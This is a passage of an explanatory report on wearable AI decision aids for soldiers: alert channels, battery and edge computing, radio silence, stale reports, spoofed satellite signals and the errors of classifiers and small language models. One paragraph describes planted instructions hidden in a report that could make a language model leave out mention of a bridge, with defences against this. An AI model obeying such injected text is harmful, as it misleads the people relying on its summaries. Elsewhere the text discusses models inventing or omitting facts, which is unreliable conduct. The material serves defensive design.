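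Vibration has some of the best field evidence. Linda Elliott and colleagues (2010) had soldiers find their way through heavily wooded Army training ground, once by day and once by night, using different navigation aids, including a belt that vibrated on the side towards the next point. They concluded that vibration can outperform visual displays when a person's eyes and mind are busy. But a belt is ideal for conveying direction, and other warnings are more complex. Vibration can signal "left" or "look at your wrist", but it cannot explain that a drone has detected what may be a fallen bridge.

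| Channel | Good for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Head-worn display | Marking a place on the ground, such as the turn-off | Clutter, and less attention to anything unmarked |
| Wrist display | A few lines with the reason and the options | The wearer has to look down; light at night |
| Speech | A short instruction when hands and eyes are busy | Takes seconds, and competes with the radio and with listening |
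| Vibration | "Look now", or a direction | Carries very few meanings |

A combination of wrist pulses and on-screen text would suit the patrol. At 02:28 the leader feels two pulses, which mean there is something to read before the next decision. The screen then shows the problem, its source, the options and the time limit, for example: "Bridge: even chance it is down. One drone picture, not confirmed. Ford: arrive 04:40. Decide by 02:40." The leader can finish stepping over a log before reading it. Speech is best kept for hazards that cannot wait.

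The device might also time its warnings better if it could estimate how busy the wearer is. The Army tried this with electrodes that recorded brain and heart activity, according to AFCEA's *Army Uses Advanced Systems to Understand What Soldiers Know*. When a team leader was overloaded, the system could delay a message or send it to the second in command. Commanders saw each person's state as a colour, from green (coping well) through yellow and red to blue (too overloaded to respond). Artificial noise made the readings less valid, and the programme's psychologists wanted to know how far they could trust a reading when nobody was watching or filming the soldier. The programme later focused on training.

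Newer systems estimate mental load from what the wearer is doing. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey, describes ProMemAssist, which uses a camera and speech to model what the wearer is probably holding in mind. It weighs each message's importance against the chance that the message will make the wearer forget something else, then delivers, delays or drops it. In a trial with tabletop tasks, it was more selective than a simpler assistant. However, those tasks didn't require people to listen for threats as soldiers must, and dropping a message is much riskier when it concerns something like the only available bridge.

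### Whether the device lightens the load

Supporters of these devices say they reduce mental work. MacCalman and colleagues made a lower cognitive load part of their definition of the hyper-enabled operator. Wilkins and colleagues explain how alerts could help. A commander who can count on an alert when something matters doesn't have to keep watching a screen and can do something more useful.

People who have worked with soldiers' equipment have often expected new devices to distract or overload soldiers. In *Tactical Display for Soldiers* (1997), a National Research Council panel warned that the Army's planned helmet display could draw the wearer's attention away from their surroundings. Henry Girolamo, who managed the Army's work on mental load, predicted that unmanned vehicles, sensors, radios, displays and robots would inundate soldiers. AFCEA reports that officials on the Army's future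 soldier programme first told him that measuring mental load would be nice to have but was not a necessity. Markoff, a former Marine Raider, expects a wrist screen to help but sees drawbacks in headsets.

The two camps are partly talking about different equipment. A display that adds a map, a video feed and other people's positions gives the wearer more to look at and removes no task. A monitor that speaks seven times in 90 minutes could remove the task of checking the map, but only if the wearer stops doing it. A patrol leader who still checks every few minutes has to handle the warnings as well. Stopping reduces the workload but leaves the leader dependent on the device for a warning when the bridge goes down.

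Wilkins and colleagues counted alerts but did not measure their users' workload, so their results don't show which of these happens. For now, the evidence from false alarms favours the sceptics. Chen's improved model interrupted more than a quarter of the cooking steps that were done correctly. An assistant with that rate of false alarms would add to a patrol leader's workload, even if each interruption took only a few seconds to dismiss.

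## Working on the soldier's own hardware when the network fails

The warning at 02:28 relied on a drone picture received by radio and a computer that could work out what the picture meant for the route. A civilian phone app would probably send that work to a data centre. The patrol may have no link to one, so it has to rely on the computers and batteries that eight people can carry on top of the medical supplies.

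### Weight, battery, heat and delay

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University studied these limits for civilian users. *Towards Wearable Cognitive Assistance* (Ha, Chen and colleagues, 2014) describes Gabriel, an assistant for people whose memory or perception has declined, for example after a stroke. Users wore Google Glass, an early pair of smart glasses, and the software recognised faces, objects and signs.

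The glasses were too weak to do this alone. When they sent a picture to a desktop computer over Wi-Fi, they got the text in it back almost ten times faster and used about a tenth of the energy. They also got so hot that the processor halved its speed after a few minutes to cool down, and the researchers had to wrap the glasses in an ice pack to get steady measurements.

Ha and colleagues wanted their wearable assistant to add only tens of milliseconds of delay, because people recognise a familiar face in as little as 370 milliseconds. A distant data centre was too slow, since an average round trip to the best-placed Amazon one took about 74 milliseconds. They instead used a cloudlet, a small server one Wi-Fi hop from the wearer's glasses. Compared with the cloud, the cloudlet cut the median response time by 80 to 200 milliseconds and the glasses' energy use by 30 to 40 per cent.

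The acceptable delay depends on the task. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *An empirical study of latency in an emerging class of edge computing*, built seven assistants, derived a target delay for each and concluded that nearby servers were crucial to meeting the targets. For assembly work, Iyengar, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Offload Shaping for Wearable Cognitive Assistance*, quote limits of 600 milliseconds, below which a faster response doesn't help users, and 2.7 seconds, above which their performance suffers. *Impact of delayed response on Wearable Cognitive Assistance* (2020) describes late guidance in table tennis as at best a nuisance and at worst a severe handicap.

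On the patrol, markers in a headset have the tightest time limit. Ha and colleagues cite a figure of 16 milliseconds for virtual reality. A slower marker appears to slide as the wearer's head turns, so the headset itself has to draw it. Advice about the bridge could take 30 seconds without harm, because the turn-off is 12 minutes away. The possible loss of the link is therefore a better reason than speed for running mission advice on the soldier's own hardware. A designer who accepts this can choose a slow, cool processor.

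Wearable processors have improved since 2014. Iyengar and colleagues ran four assembly assistants on three newer headsets. Without a server, two of the headsets could recognise a step within 600 milliseconds, though one could do so only with the smallest model. A cloudlet running larger models was still more accurate on three of the four tasks. The fastest headset, the Magic Leap 2, drew more than 15 watts before it did any recognition.

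Cloudlets have been slower to spread. In 2022 Mahadev Satyanarayanan, a leader of the Carnegie Mellon work, listed wider use of these servers first among the things the field was waiting for. He suggested in *Wearable Cognitive Assistance* (2022) that the field might need a dormant period while the technology caught up. Nobody will have installed a cloudlet along the patrol's route anyway, so the nearest equivalent is a computer in a soldier's pack.

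Ha and colleagues also tried this, with a laptop as the fallback. The laptop took about twice as long as the cloudlet to find objects in full-resolution pictures, but about the same time once they lowered the resolution. At still lower resolutions, the software missed few objects but reported many more buildings and cars that weren't there, so a patrol that saved power this way would get more false alarms.

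Heat is also a problem. In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) ran a small language model 20 times in a row on each of several devices. An iPhone 16 Pro in a room at 22 °C lost about 40 per cent of its speed within three runs. A phone in a pouch against body armour in summer would probably slow down sooner.

### Small models on portable hardware

A phone can run a language model with roughly one to four billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), usually after each is compressed to about four bits. *The Battery Price of edge AI* (Guégain and Coignion, 2026) tested 18 versions of such models on two phones and found that four-bit versions were the most energy-efficient. Compressing further to two bits saved no more energy.

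Models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The table combines the speeds that Tummalapalli and colleagues measured with those in *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the military software company EdgeRunner AI.

| Model | Hardware | Tokens written per second | Power | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Raspberry Pi 5 board with an AI chip | 6.9 | 1.9 W (doubtful) | Tummalapalli and colleagues |
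| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra, once hot | About 10 | Not reported | Tummalapalli and colleagues |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | iPhone 16 Pro, once hot | 23.7 | Not reported | Tummalapalli and colleagues |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | Laptop with an RTX 4050 graphics chip | 131.7 | 34 W | Tummalapalli and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-20b, 20 billion | MacBook Air M3 | 23 | Not reported | FitzGerald and colleagues |
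| gpt-oss-20b, 20 billion | MacBook Pro M4 Max | 95 | Not reported | FitzGerald and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-20b, 20 billion | RTX 5090 desktop graphics card | 262 | Not reported | FitzGerald and colleagues |

A 40-word warning is about 55 tokens, so the Raspberry Pi would write it in eight seconds and the hot iPhone in just over two. Both are fast enough for the bridge. However, the same paper reports that the Pi draws 1.9 watts under load and about 3.5 watts when idle, so the figure under load must leave something out.

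EdgeRunner 20B is OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, trained further on 1.6 million records drawn from military documents. FitzGerald and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5 on four sets of military questions at three levels of reasoning effort. EdgeRunner 20B did significantly better in three of the 12 comparisons and significantly worse in two, and the other seven showed no clear difference.

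The company's claim of parity is generous. On the 142 cyber questions at medium effort, EdgeRunner 20B made 39 per cent more errors than GPT-5, but the test was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. On the combat medic questions at high effort, it made about 69 per cent more errors. EdgeRunner wrote the tests, keeps them secret and had another language model mark the answers. GPT-5 dates from 2025 and is no longer among the best models.

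Still, it is impressive that a model on a laptop comes this close, and a patrol could use one to look up a procedure. But the questions have answers in official documents, so a good score is not evidence that the model would notice a plan going wrong.

FitzGerald and colleagues also describe a model that monitors events in the background, reading 10,000 tokens and writing 1,500 every minute. At the speeds the company gives, a MacBook Air would need about 93 seconds to do each minute's work, so it would fall further behind. A MacBook Pro would need about 22 seconds.

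Reading text can take a language model a lot of energy as well as time. *How Do Prompt Variations Affect Energy Consumption in On-Device LLMs?* (2026) reports that three small models used three to six times as much energy for each token they read as for each one they wrote, although a fourth showed the opposite. Feeding the whole mission log to a language model every minute would therefore waste the battery. Ordinary software can compare the patrol's pace with its deadline using almost no energy, leaving the language model for spoken questions and free-text reports.

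Greg Sands, an investor in Smack Technologies, makes a similar argument in the company's announcement. He says the right model for a mission is more likely to be "small and physics-based than large and language-based". His investment could bias him, but the patrol's route arithmetic supports the point.

#### How long a battery would last

Suppose a soldier's worn computer, step sensor and smart glasses all run on one battery with the same capacity as a Pixel 8 phone's. Guégain and Coignion list that battery at 4.575 Ah and 3.89 V, so it holds 4.575 Ah × 3.89 V = 17.8 watt-hours.

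| Part | Average power | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Worn computer, awake with its screen off | 0.8 W | An idle Galaxy S24 Ultra |
| Step sensor | 0.2 W | The South Korean module |
| Glasses that recognise images all the time | 1.4 W | Google Glass, as Iyengar and colleagues measured it |
| Language model, ten seconds every five minutes | 0.4 W | A phone at its maximum of 12 W |
| Total | 2.8 W | |

Battery life = 17.8 / 2.8 = 6.4 hours

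The patrol could need three hours to reach the aid post and another three to return, so the battery would barely last. This estimate of battery life leaves out the radio, the display and the effect of cold. If the language model ran continuously, the battery would be flat in about 1.3 hours.

The glasses use half the power, so they are the best place to save it. If they recognised images for only a tenth of the time, near landmarks and junctions, the battery would last almost 12 hours. *Towards Scalable Edge-Native Applications* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2019) used the same principle to reduce the load on a cloudlet. Its assistants checked the camera often when the user was about to finish a step and rarely in between. This and other savings cut the load by up to 40 per cent. A soldier's glasses could miss something important while the camera is off.

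A more powerful squad computer is heavy mainly because of its batteries. The laptop chip in the first table would use about 205 watt-hours in six hours of continuous work, which would require roughly a kilogram of lithium-ion batteries.

### Which functions have to be on the body

Carnegie Mellon University's *The Role of Edge Offload for Hardware-Accelerated Mobile Devices* presents nearby servers and faster on-device chips as complementary. For the patrol, a useful way to divide the work is to keep on each soldier's own device whatever that soldier would still need after losing contact with the other seven.

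| Where it runs | Functions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| On the body | Position, clock, mission table, route arithmetic, age of each report, the warning itself | A soldier who is alone still has to reach the right place on time |
| Squad computer | Combining eight soldiers' maps, describing pictures, searching manuals, answering spoken questions | Heavy work that can wait for seconds or minutes |
| Distant server | New drone pictures, flood forecasts, retraining of models, storage of logs and health data | It needs outside data, or nobody on the patrol needs the result tonight |

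Retraining belongs in the last row for now. Justin Neroda, a vice president at Booz Allen Hamilton, told Munoz in *AI development, training at the tactical edge inches towards reality* that current military tools can run their models in the field but hardly ever train them there. If the image classifier keeps mistaking a shadow for a missing span, the soldier can correct the entry for this bridge, but the classifier will keep making the same mistake until someone can install a better version.

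### Radio silence and the stages of disconnection

Anyone with suitable receivers can detect a radio transmission and estimate where it came from. A unit that wants to stay hidden may therefore switch off its transmitters for hours, even when the network is working. Designers should treat disconnection as a normal state, because a device that raised an alarm after every 20 minutes without contact would distract a patrol that had chosen silence. The device also must not transmit without being told to, for example to retry a message or upload a pulse rate. Even the short-range link between a headset and a squad computer gives off a signal, so the equipment also needs a cable option.

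Many soldiers have no data link in the first place. Booth (2024), in *Soldier as a Sensor*, says that British soldiers on foot had only analogue voice radio below battlegroup level. Ian Kalin, chief executive of TurbineOne, told Federal News Network in August 2026 that about 80 per cent of national security professionals cannot use AI tools that depend on the cloud. Booth and Kalin both run companies that sell products meant to solve this problem, and Kalin's figure is a rough one drawn from TurbineOne's experience, not from a survey.

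A patrol can lose the network gradually, and each stage takes away different information.

| Stage | What the device still has | What it should show | What it should stop showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full link | New reports from outside, and receipts for its own messages | Current estimates, each with its time | A "live" label on anything that has stopped updating |
| Brief gaps | Everything up to the last contact | The time of that contact, and any messages still waiting | Other units as exact points on the map |
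| Squad only | The squad's sensors, positions and sightings | What the squad has seen, kept apart from older outside reports | Any statement that the route ahead is clear |
| Alone | Its own sensors, the clock, the stored map and the mission table | The route, the next decision point and the agreed meeting place | The squad's current position, or that it is still following the same plan |

A neighbouring patrol walking at 3 km/h can move 500 m during a ten-minute network outage. A fixed marker would wrongly suggest that the patrol's exact position is still known, so the map should replace it with a circle whose radius grows by 50 m a minute, and remove the circle once it is too large to be useful.

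A soldier separated from the others also loses the radio distances that limited the drift in the step count. The device can still give the ford as the fallback and calculate the soldier's arrival time, but it cannot determine whether the other seven have already turned off.

The wearer needs to notice each change of stage without getting a stream of alerts. Ha and colleagues suggested a sound or visual signal, delayed so that a link that keeps dropping and returning does not set it off repeatedly. For instance, the device might report a lost link after one minute but wait for two minutes of steady contact before reporting that the link is back.

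A patrol with its transmitters off can still receive broadcasts, so its picture of the bridge may be up to date while headquarters does not know where the patrol is. The display should show separately when the device last received data and when headquarters last confirmed receiving data from it.

### How old a report is

Engineers define the age of information as the time since the newest observation received was made. If a drone photographs the bridge at 01:20 and the picture reaches the patrol at 02:20, the information is already an hour old when it arrives.

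What matters to the patrol is how old its information about the bridge will be when it arrives at 03:20. Suppose a flooded river has a 5 per cent chance of destroying the bridge in each hour, and somebody last saw the bridge open *t* hours before the patrol arrives.

Chance that the bridge is down = 1 − 0.95^*t*

| Last seen open | Age at 03:20 | Chance that it is down |
|---|---|---|
| 01:20 | 2 hours | 10 per cent |
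| 23:20 | 4 hours | 19 per cent |
| 21:20 | 6 hours | 26 per cent |

The chance that the bridge is down passes the 22 per cent warning threshold about 4 hours and 50 minutes after the last report. If that report is six hours old, the device should therefore warn the patrol leader, even though nobody has reported any damage. The warning should give the reason, such as "Bridge: no sighting since 21:20", because "bridge may be down" would suggest that someone had seen damage.

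The hourly risk matters as much as the age of the report. The patrol's original table gave a 10 per cent chance at 02:20, based on a sighting more than eight hours earlier, which implies a risk of only about 1.3 per cent an hour. If the true risk were between 2 and 10 per cent an hour, the chance six hours after a report would be between 11 and 47 per cent. An engineer who knows the bridge should set the hourly figure before departure, and the device should raise it if the river rises faster than expected. Assuming a constant risk is also a simplification, since a flood does most of its damage near its peak.

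The same flood could make the ford impassable too. The 22 per cent threshold applies only if the ford is passable, so it needs adjusting when the ford report is also old. On the earlier scale of harm, staying silent about a six-hour-old bridge report scores 26 and sending the patrol to a passable ford scores 22. If the ford has more than about a 4 per cent chance of being impassable, advising the detour does more harm than staying silent. The device should then tell the leader that both reports are old and, if the patrol can use its radio, suggest asking for a new sighting of either crossing.

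Reports go out of date at different rates. A report that a bridge is down stays true all night, because nobody will rebuild it before morning, but a report of a parked vehicle may be useless after ten minutes. Each kind of report therefore needs its own expiry rule, because a single expiry time would discard reports that are still accurate and keep outdated ones.

### Passing messages on and merging records

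When there is no continuous path between sender and receiver, devices can use store-and-forward messaging. Each device keeps a message until it connects to another that can take the message further. A neighbouring patrol could pass news of the bridge to a supply vehicle, which passes it to the aid patrol an hour later. As well as its identifier, the message has to include the time of the original sighting so that the last device can calculate how old the news is.

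When the link is slow, the sender should put short messages that affect a decision first, and delete any that a newer one has replaced. At 10 kilobits a second, a 200-byte message takes about a sixth of a second to send, and a one-megabyte photograph takes more than 13 minutes. If the photograph goes first at 02:28, the words "bridge down" arrive after the patrol has passed the turn-off. Iyengar and colleagues more than halved the data they sent by cropping pictures to the part that mattered.

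Booth describes a smartwatch that let US special operations troops prepare short messages in advance and send them from the wrist through their existing radio. Prepared messages are small, and software can process them without inferring what the sender meant, but they are less useful for events nobody foresaw.

Sending updates more often can leave the receiver with older information. If updates arrive faster than the link or the processor can handle them, they queue, and each one is old by the time it gets through. Ha and colleagues' video system processed most frames too late to be of use when there was no limit on the number in progress. With the limit, it dropped many frames at the source but answered most of the rest on time.

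When two devices reconnect, their records may disagree. It is better for them to combine their lists of original observations, remove the duplicates and recalculate the estimate, because they then reach the same answer whatever order the reports came in. The simplest rule is to keep whichever entry arrived last, but the result then depends on the order in which devices reconnected.

Suppose one soldier's device holds the classifier's "down" label from 00:30, and another's holds a scout's sighting of the bridge standing at 01:00. A fallen bridge does not repair itself, so one report must be wrong. If the scout is as reliable as the classifier, the reports cancel out and the chance returns to its original 10 per cent. If the times were reversed, both reports could be right because the bridge might have fallen in between, so the later "down" should count for more than the earlier sighting.

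If the drone operator withdraws a report, the devices have to store the withdrawal. If they only deleted the report, the next device with an old copy would bring it back.

Orders need another method, because averaging two destinations would send the patrol to a point between them. Each version of the mission table should record which version it replaced. If one device holds version 4 and another holds version 5, which replaced version 4, then version 5 applies. But if the patrol leader and the second-in-command both changed version 4 while they were apart, neither change replaces the other. The device should show the two versions side by side and let the leader choose.

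### When headquarters has changed the mission

A scout or a drone can check the bridge, but no sensor can detect that the commander has changed the aim. Suppose the link fails at 02:05, and at 02:15 headquarters learns that the doctors have moved and orders the delivery redirected to a different aid post. The patrol crosses the bridge and reaches the original aid post at 04:00, so the delivery fails even though every entry in the device's table is satisfied.

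The device cannot prevent this alone, but instead of "mission complete" it should show "Reached the aid post in the 23:00 order. No contact since 02:05." That might prompt the leader to ask, before the patrol unloads, why nobody is waiting.

To reduce the risk before departure, the commander can give each entry in the table a time or event after which the patrol should check it again, and can say which changes are likely and what to do if the patrol hears nothing. A mission's purpose usually changes less often than its details, so it helps to record that the supplies are for the doctors, not just which building they are going to. If the patrol meets someone who knows that the doctors have moved, the leader can see at once that the destination is out of date.

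A listening time shortly before the decision point would also help. The patrol could turn on its receiver from 02:30 to 02:35 without transmitting, while headquarters broadcasts the number of the current mission table. The number takes only a few bytes, so it may get through when a full order does not. If it differs from the number on the device, the leader knows that something has changed and can decide whether to break radio silence to find out what. If the patrol hears nothing, the device should record that it received no update, because the order may still have changed.

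Headquarters cannot tell whether a silent patrol received the change. Its software should keep showing the last version the patrol acknowledged, and planners should allow for the patrol turning up at either aid post. The version numbers prevent a late message from overwriting a newer one, such as when an order issued at 00:10 arrives by store-and-forward at 02:30, after one issued at 02:15. The device must also check who sent each order, because an opponent could forge one.

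### The Army's 2026 exercises

The US Army practised for poor communications in 2026, but there is little public evidence from those exercises. In the spring the 4th Infantry Division held an exercise called Ivy Mass with Next-Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the Army's new data-sharing system. Defense Daily's *Anduril Details Scaling Up NGC2 Work At Division-Level Ivy Mass Exercise* (2026) includes an official Army photograph taken at Fort Carson, Colorado, on 8 May. Its caption describes soldiers and an industry partner in a "pre-rehearsal" for an exercise with denied, degraded, intermittent and low-bandwidth communications. This confirms that the Army was preparing to train in such conditions, but not how the equipment performed.

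The claim of success comes from Anduril. Zach Kramer, who works on mission command there, said the company had expanded its work across the whole division, and that this scale was necessary to prove the system could serve the entire Army. Connecting a division is an achievement, but it doesn't show that the system helps soldiers after the connection fails. Neither Kramer's statement nor the caption gives how long the outages lasted, how old the soldiers' data was, or how many wrong entries remained when units reconnected.

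NGC2 also serves a whole division, whose command posts and vehicles can carry far larger computers and batteries than a person can. Good results from it would be only weak evidence that a device worn by one soldier would work. The August 2026 announcement from Smack Technologies gives no test results for Alpha either.

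## How the device comes to give wrong advice

Suppose the patrol leader reads "Bridge down. Take the ford" at 02:35, turns off and loses 40 minutes, but the bridge was standing. Several faults could have produced that message. A neighbouring unit may have reported a different bridge, or the drone's image classifier may have mistaken a shadow for a missing span. The software may have counted one sighting twice. Or it may have correctly estimated that the bridge was standing while the screen still showed a message from a rehearsal. The leader sees the same words in each case, but the faults need different fixes. A better camera, for example, would not correct a report that names the wrong bridge.

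Designers can look for these faults by checking, in order, what information the device receives, what the software recognises in it, what it infers, and what it displays. Each stage can fail while the others work correctly. The device can also fail to give a warning when one is due, which leaves the wearer with no advice to question.

### Wrong input

Most wrong inputs are honest mistakes. For example, a scout who means the footbridge gives the grid reference of a road bridge, or someone types 03:20 for 02:30. The rest of the software then works correctly on a false entry. These mistakes usually show up as conflicts with data already on the device, as when a report places a bridge 900 m from any river. Software can compare each new report with the map and the clock, and ask the sender about any that don't fit. A report about the wrong bridge on the right river would pass this check, so the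 device should also read the place back to the sender by name.

A report can also be true when it enters the system and false by the time someone uses it. Rules for handling reports as they age help only if someone is responsible for applying them. The strike on a school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026 is a reported case of outdated information being used, at a much higher level of command. Two US missiles killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

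The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They say the school's site was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite pictures show walls and entrances separating the school from the military base, apparently by 2017. One analyst reportedly noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. Some staff at US Central Command expected Maven, Palantir's software for coordinating operations, to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why.

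Palantir replies that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its report when the article appeared on 21 September, and the US had not publicly accepted responsibility. Outsiders therefore can't judge how much stale data mattered compared with the other causes the officials named, including rushed planning and deep cuts to the teams that assess harm to civilians.

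If the officials are right, some staff relied on a check that the supplier never agreed to provide. The same could happen on a small scale with the patrol's map of the village, which comes from a drone scan the day before. The leader may assume the device will flag new houses, while the supplier assumes the Army keeps the map current. The specification should state who or what checks the age of each kind of entry.

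#### False satellite signals

When an opponent jams satellite signals, the receiver usually shows that it has no position. A false signal is more dangerous because the receiver accepts it and shows a precise but wrong position. The device then has to detect the problem using its other sensors.

A sudden jump in the reported position is easy to catch. At 02:20 the step sensor puts the patrol 1,000 m along the track, with an uncertainty of 20 m. If a satellite fix then puts it at 1,300 m, with a stated uncertainty of 5 m, the 300 m gap is far larger than either uncertainty.

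Expected disagreement = √(20² + 5²) = 20.6 m

The actual gap of 300 m is almost 15 times as large, so the software should reject the fix and show the conflict.

A slow shift is harder to detect. If the false position moves along the track 5 per cent faster than the patrol does, the error after 1,000 m is 50 m, or 2.4 times the expected disagreement. Ordinary errors would produce a gap that large between one and two times in a hundred, so it is suspicious but not conclusive. A filter that uses satellite fixes to correct its estimate of stride length may increase the estimate to match the false positions, which removes the gap. The device should therefore keep a second track that satellite fixes never correct, and compare both tracks with the map at each landmark.

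Eight soldiers can also detect false satellite signals by comparing their receivers, because a single transmitter sending such signals tends to make every receiver in range calculate the same position. If the patrol's radios measure 60 m between the first and last soldiers but the satellite fixes put them in the same spot, the device should stop using the satellite fixes and show that it has done so.

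#### Planted reports and unauthorised access

An opponent with a captured radio could falsely report that the bridge is down. A digital signature lets the device check which equipment sent a message and whether anyone altered it on the way, but not who was holding the equipment or whether the report is true. The software should also look for reports that the sender was unlikely to be in a position to make, such as a sighting of the bridge from a unit whose last known position was 10 km away. If a single unsupported report would change the route, the leader needs to see that no other report backs it up.

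Language models are also vulnerable to planted instructions. They receive instructions and data as one stream of text, so a sentence hidden in a report can act as an instruction, for example to leave out any mention of the bridge. Filters catch some of these sentences, but it is safer to prevent the model that reads reports from changing the mission table, and to keep the original reports where the leader can open them.

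To trace a planted entry, investigators need a record of who made it. The prototype of the Army's NGC2 network did not log what users did, according to an internal Army memo written on 5 September 2025 by Gabriele Chiulli, the prototype's authorising official. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) quotes the memo. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance. The prototype also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment.

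Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot and said normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said no vulnerabilities were found in its own platform, which may be true but doesn't address the concerns about access and logging across the whole system. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, described the memo as part of a process for sorting and reducing the weaknesses. Collins (2025), in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, also reports that the Army worked with the developer to "mitigate" them, which is a weaker claim than "Resolves" in the title.

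The Army has since chosen Anduril's Lattice software to carry NGC2's data and applications as it extends the network across the force, DefenseScoop (2026) reported in June. L3Harris also planned to connect Lattice to its soldier-worn goggles, so a false entry in the software might eventually reach a headset.

By August 2026, Army officials were describing much tighter security. According to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before use, and security teams keep scanning it afterwards. In a recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. This is a clear improvement on a system without logs, but a second assessment against the memo's list would be better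 evidence than officials' statements to reporters.

Quarantining an application that carried drone reports would also stop those reports from reaching the patrol's device. Its map would then look the same as on a night when nothing had happened, so the display has to show that the feed is off. Axios also found that some soldiers kept whiteboard maps as backups because they were still learning to use their new tablets. Keeping such a backup is sensible even for experienced users, because nobody can alter a whiteboard over the network.

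### Wrong recognition

An image classifier learns which patterns in its training pictures go with each label. Nobody gives it a rule that a standing bridge reaches both banks. If most of the fallen bridges in its training set were surrounded by brown floodwater, it may rely on the water and label a sound bridge over a muddy river "down". It could still score well in a test, because test pictures often come from the same collection as the training pictures and share their coincidences.

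Sara Beery, Grant Van Horn and Pietro Perona measured this effect in 2018 with pictures from automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. Their classifier's error rate more than doubled at camera sites missing from its training data, although the region and the animals were the same. Newer models have similar trouble. For ImageNet-D, a 2024 test set, Chenshuang Zhang and colleagues used an image generator to show familiar objects with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials. Accuracy fell by up to 60 per cent. The team chose pictures that several models had already got wrong, so the usual drop in field use should be smaller.

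The patrol's drone faces harder conditions in some respects than those in either test. It is flying in darkness and rain, and it sees the bridge at an angle, when the bridge may be half under water. Suppose that on this river its classifier's hit rate falls from 90 to 60 per cent and its false alarm rate rises from 10 to 30 per cent. The classifier is then twice as likely to label a fallen bridge "down" as a standing one, instead of nine times as likely.

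Odds that the bridge is down = 1/9 × 2 = 2/9, or a chance of 18 per cent

The device still multiplies by nine and shows 50 per cent. With the correct figure, the chance would be below the 22 per cent needed for a warning, so the device should have quietly requested another picture.

The classifier's confidence score is a poor guide to whether a label is right, because classifiers often give high scores to pictures unlike any in their training. A better sign of error is a label that keeps changing as the drone circles, or one that conflicts with something the soldiers can see. Software can also measure how much a picture differs from the training set and give the label less weight when the difference is large.

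The drone operator can check the classifier on the night by photographing three bridges that are known to be standing, with the same camera in the same light. If the 10 per cent false alarm rate still held, the classifier would call two or more of them "down" less than 3 per cent of the time. Two wrong labels would be good evidence that the earlier test results don't apply here. The check takes flying time, and it covers only false alarms, since there may be no fallen bridge nearby to photograph.

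### Wrong reasoning

Software can also draw a wrong conclusion from correct information. Ordinary programs do this when a rule is wrong or a link is missing. For example, the device might use the patrol's track pace of 3 km/h for a steep path on the way to the ford. If the soldiers manage only 2 km/h there, each kilometre takes 30 minutes instead of 20, and they reach the aid post at 05:40 instead of the predicted 04:40.

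If the device uses a wrong rule to predict arrival times, the predicted time may slip by, say, ten minutes with every kilometre. One slip could be a rest stop, but two in a row in the same direction suggest that the rule is wrong. The device can detect this by comparing each forecast with the actual time at the next landmark. Such errors are repeatable, so a developer who finds one can usually fix it permanently.

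#### Facts that a language model invents

A language model's errors are less predictable. The model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next token, given the text so far. This process doesn't reliably distinguish details that are in a report from details that such reports usually contain. If an order has no deadline, or a scout's message has no time, the model can therefore invent a plausible one.

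Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that common tests make hallucination worse by rewarding guesses. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 75 per cent. A buyer could use such scoring to choose a model for the patrol.

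Small models store fewer facts, so they have more gaps to fill. EdgeRunner AI built its military model from gpt-oss-20b. According to OpenAI's August 2025 model card, gpt-oss-20b, without access to any documents, gave wrong answers to 53 per cent of a set of questions about people and 91 per cent of a set of short factual questions. The larger gpt-oss-120b got 49 and 78 per cent wrong. The factual questions were deliberately hard, and EdgeRunner's extra training may have changed the rates on military subjects. Even so, a soldier should not ask a model this small to recall facts from memory.

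Models are far more accurate when their input includes the source text. In 2025 Vectara, a company that sells document-search software, published a comparison of how often models added unsupported statements when summarising short documents. The best large models did so in about 1 per cent of summaries. Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, which is small enough for a phone, did so in about 16 per cent. At that rate, if the errors were independent, a device that summarised ten reports would have an 83 per cent chance of adding an unsupported statement to at least one. Vectara used another model to judge the summaries, so these rates are approximate.

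A model can also detect a real problem but describe it wrongly, as the one in Chen's cooking tests often did. A patrol leader who gets such a warning may check for the problem described, not find it, and walk on.

#### Facts that a language model leaves out

Omissions are harder to notice because the remaining text reads normally. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) examined 4,900 summaries that ten language models wrote of scientific texts. Many of the summaries left out the limits on a finding and stated it too broadly. Three of the models, including ChatGPT-4o, did this in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the task. Telling the models to be accurate did not fix the problem. Newer models may do better, but they would have to do much better before soldiers could rely on them.

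Suppose a scout reports to a patrol carrying heavy supplies, "Bridge standing, one rail gone, crossed without packs." A model might shorten this to "Bridge passable". That is a fair summary for many readers, but it omits a detail this patrol needs, which is that the scout crossed without packs.

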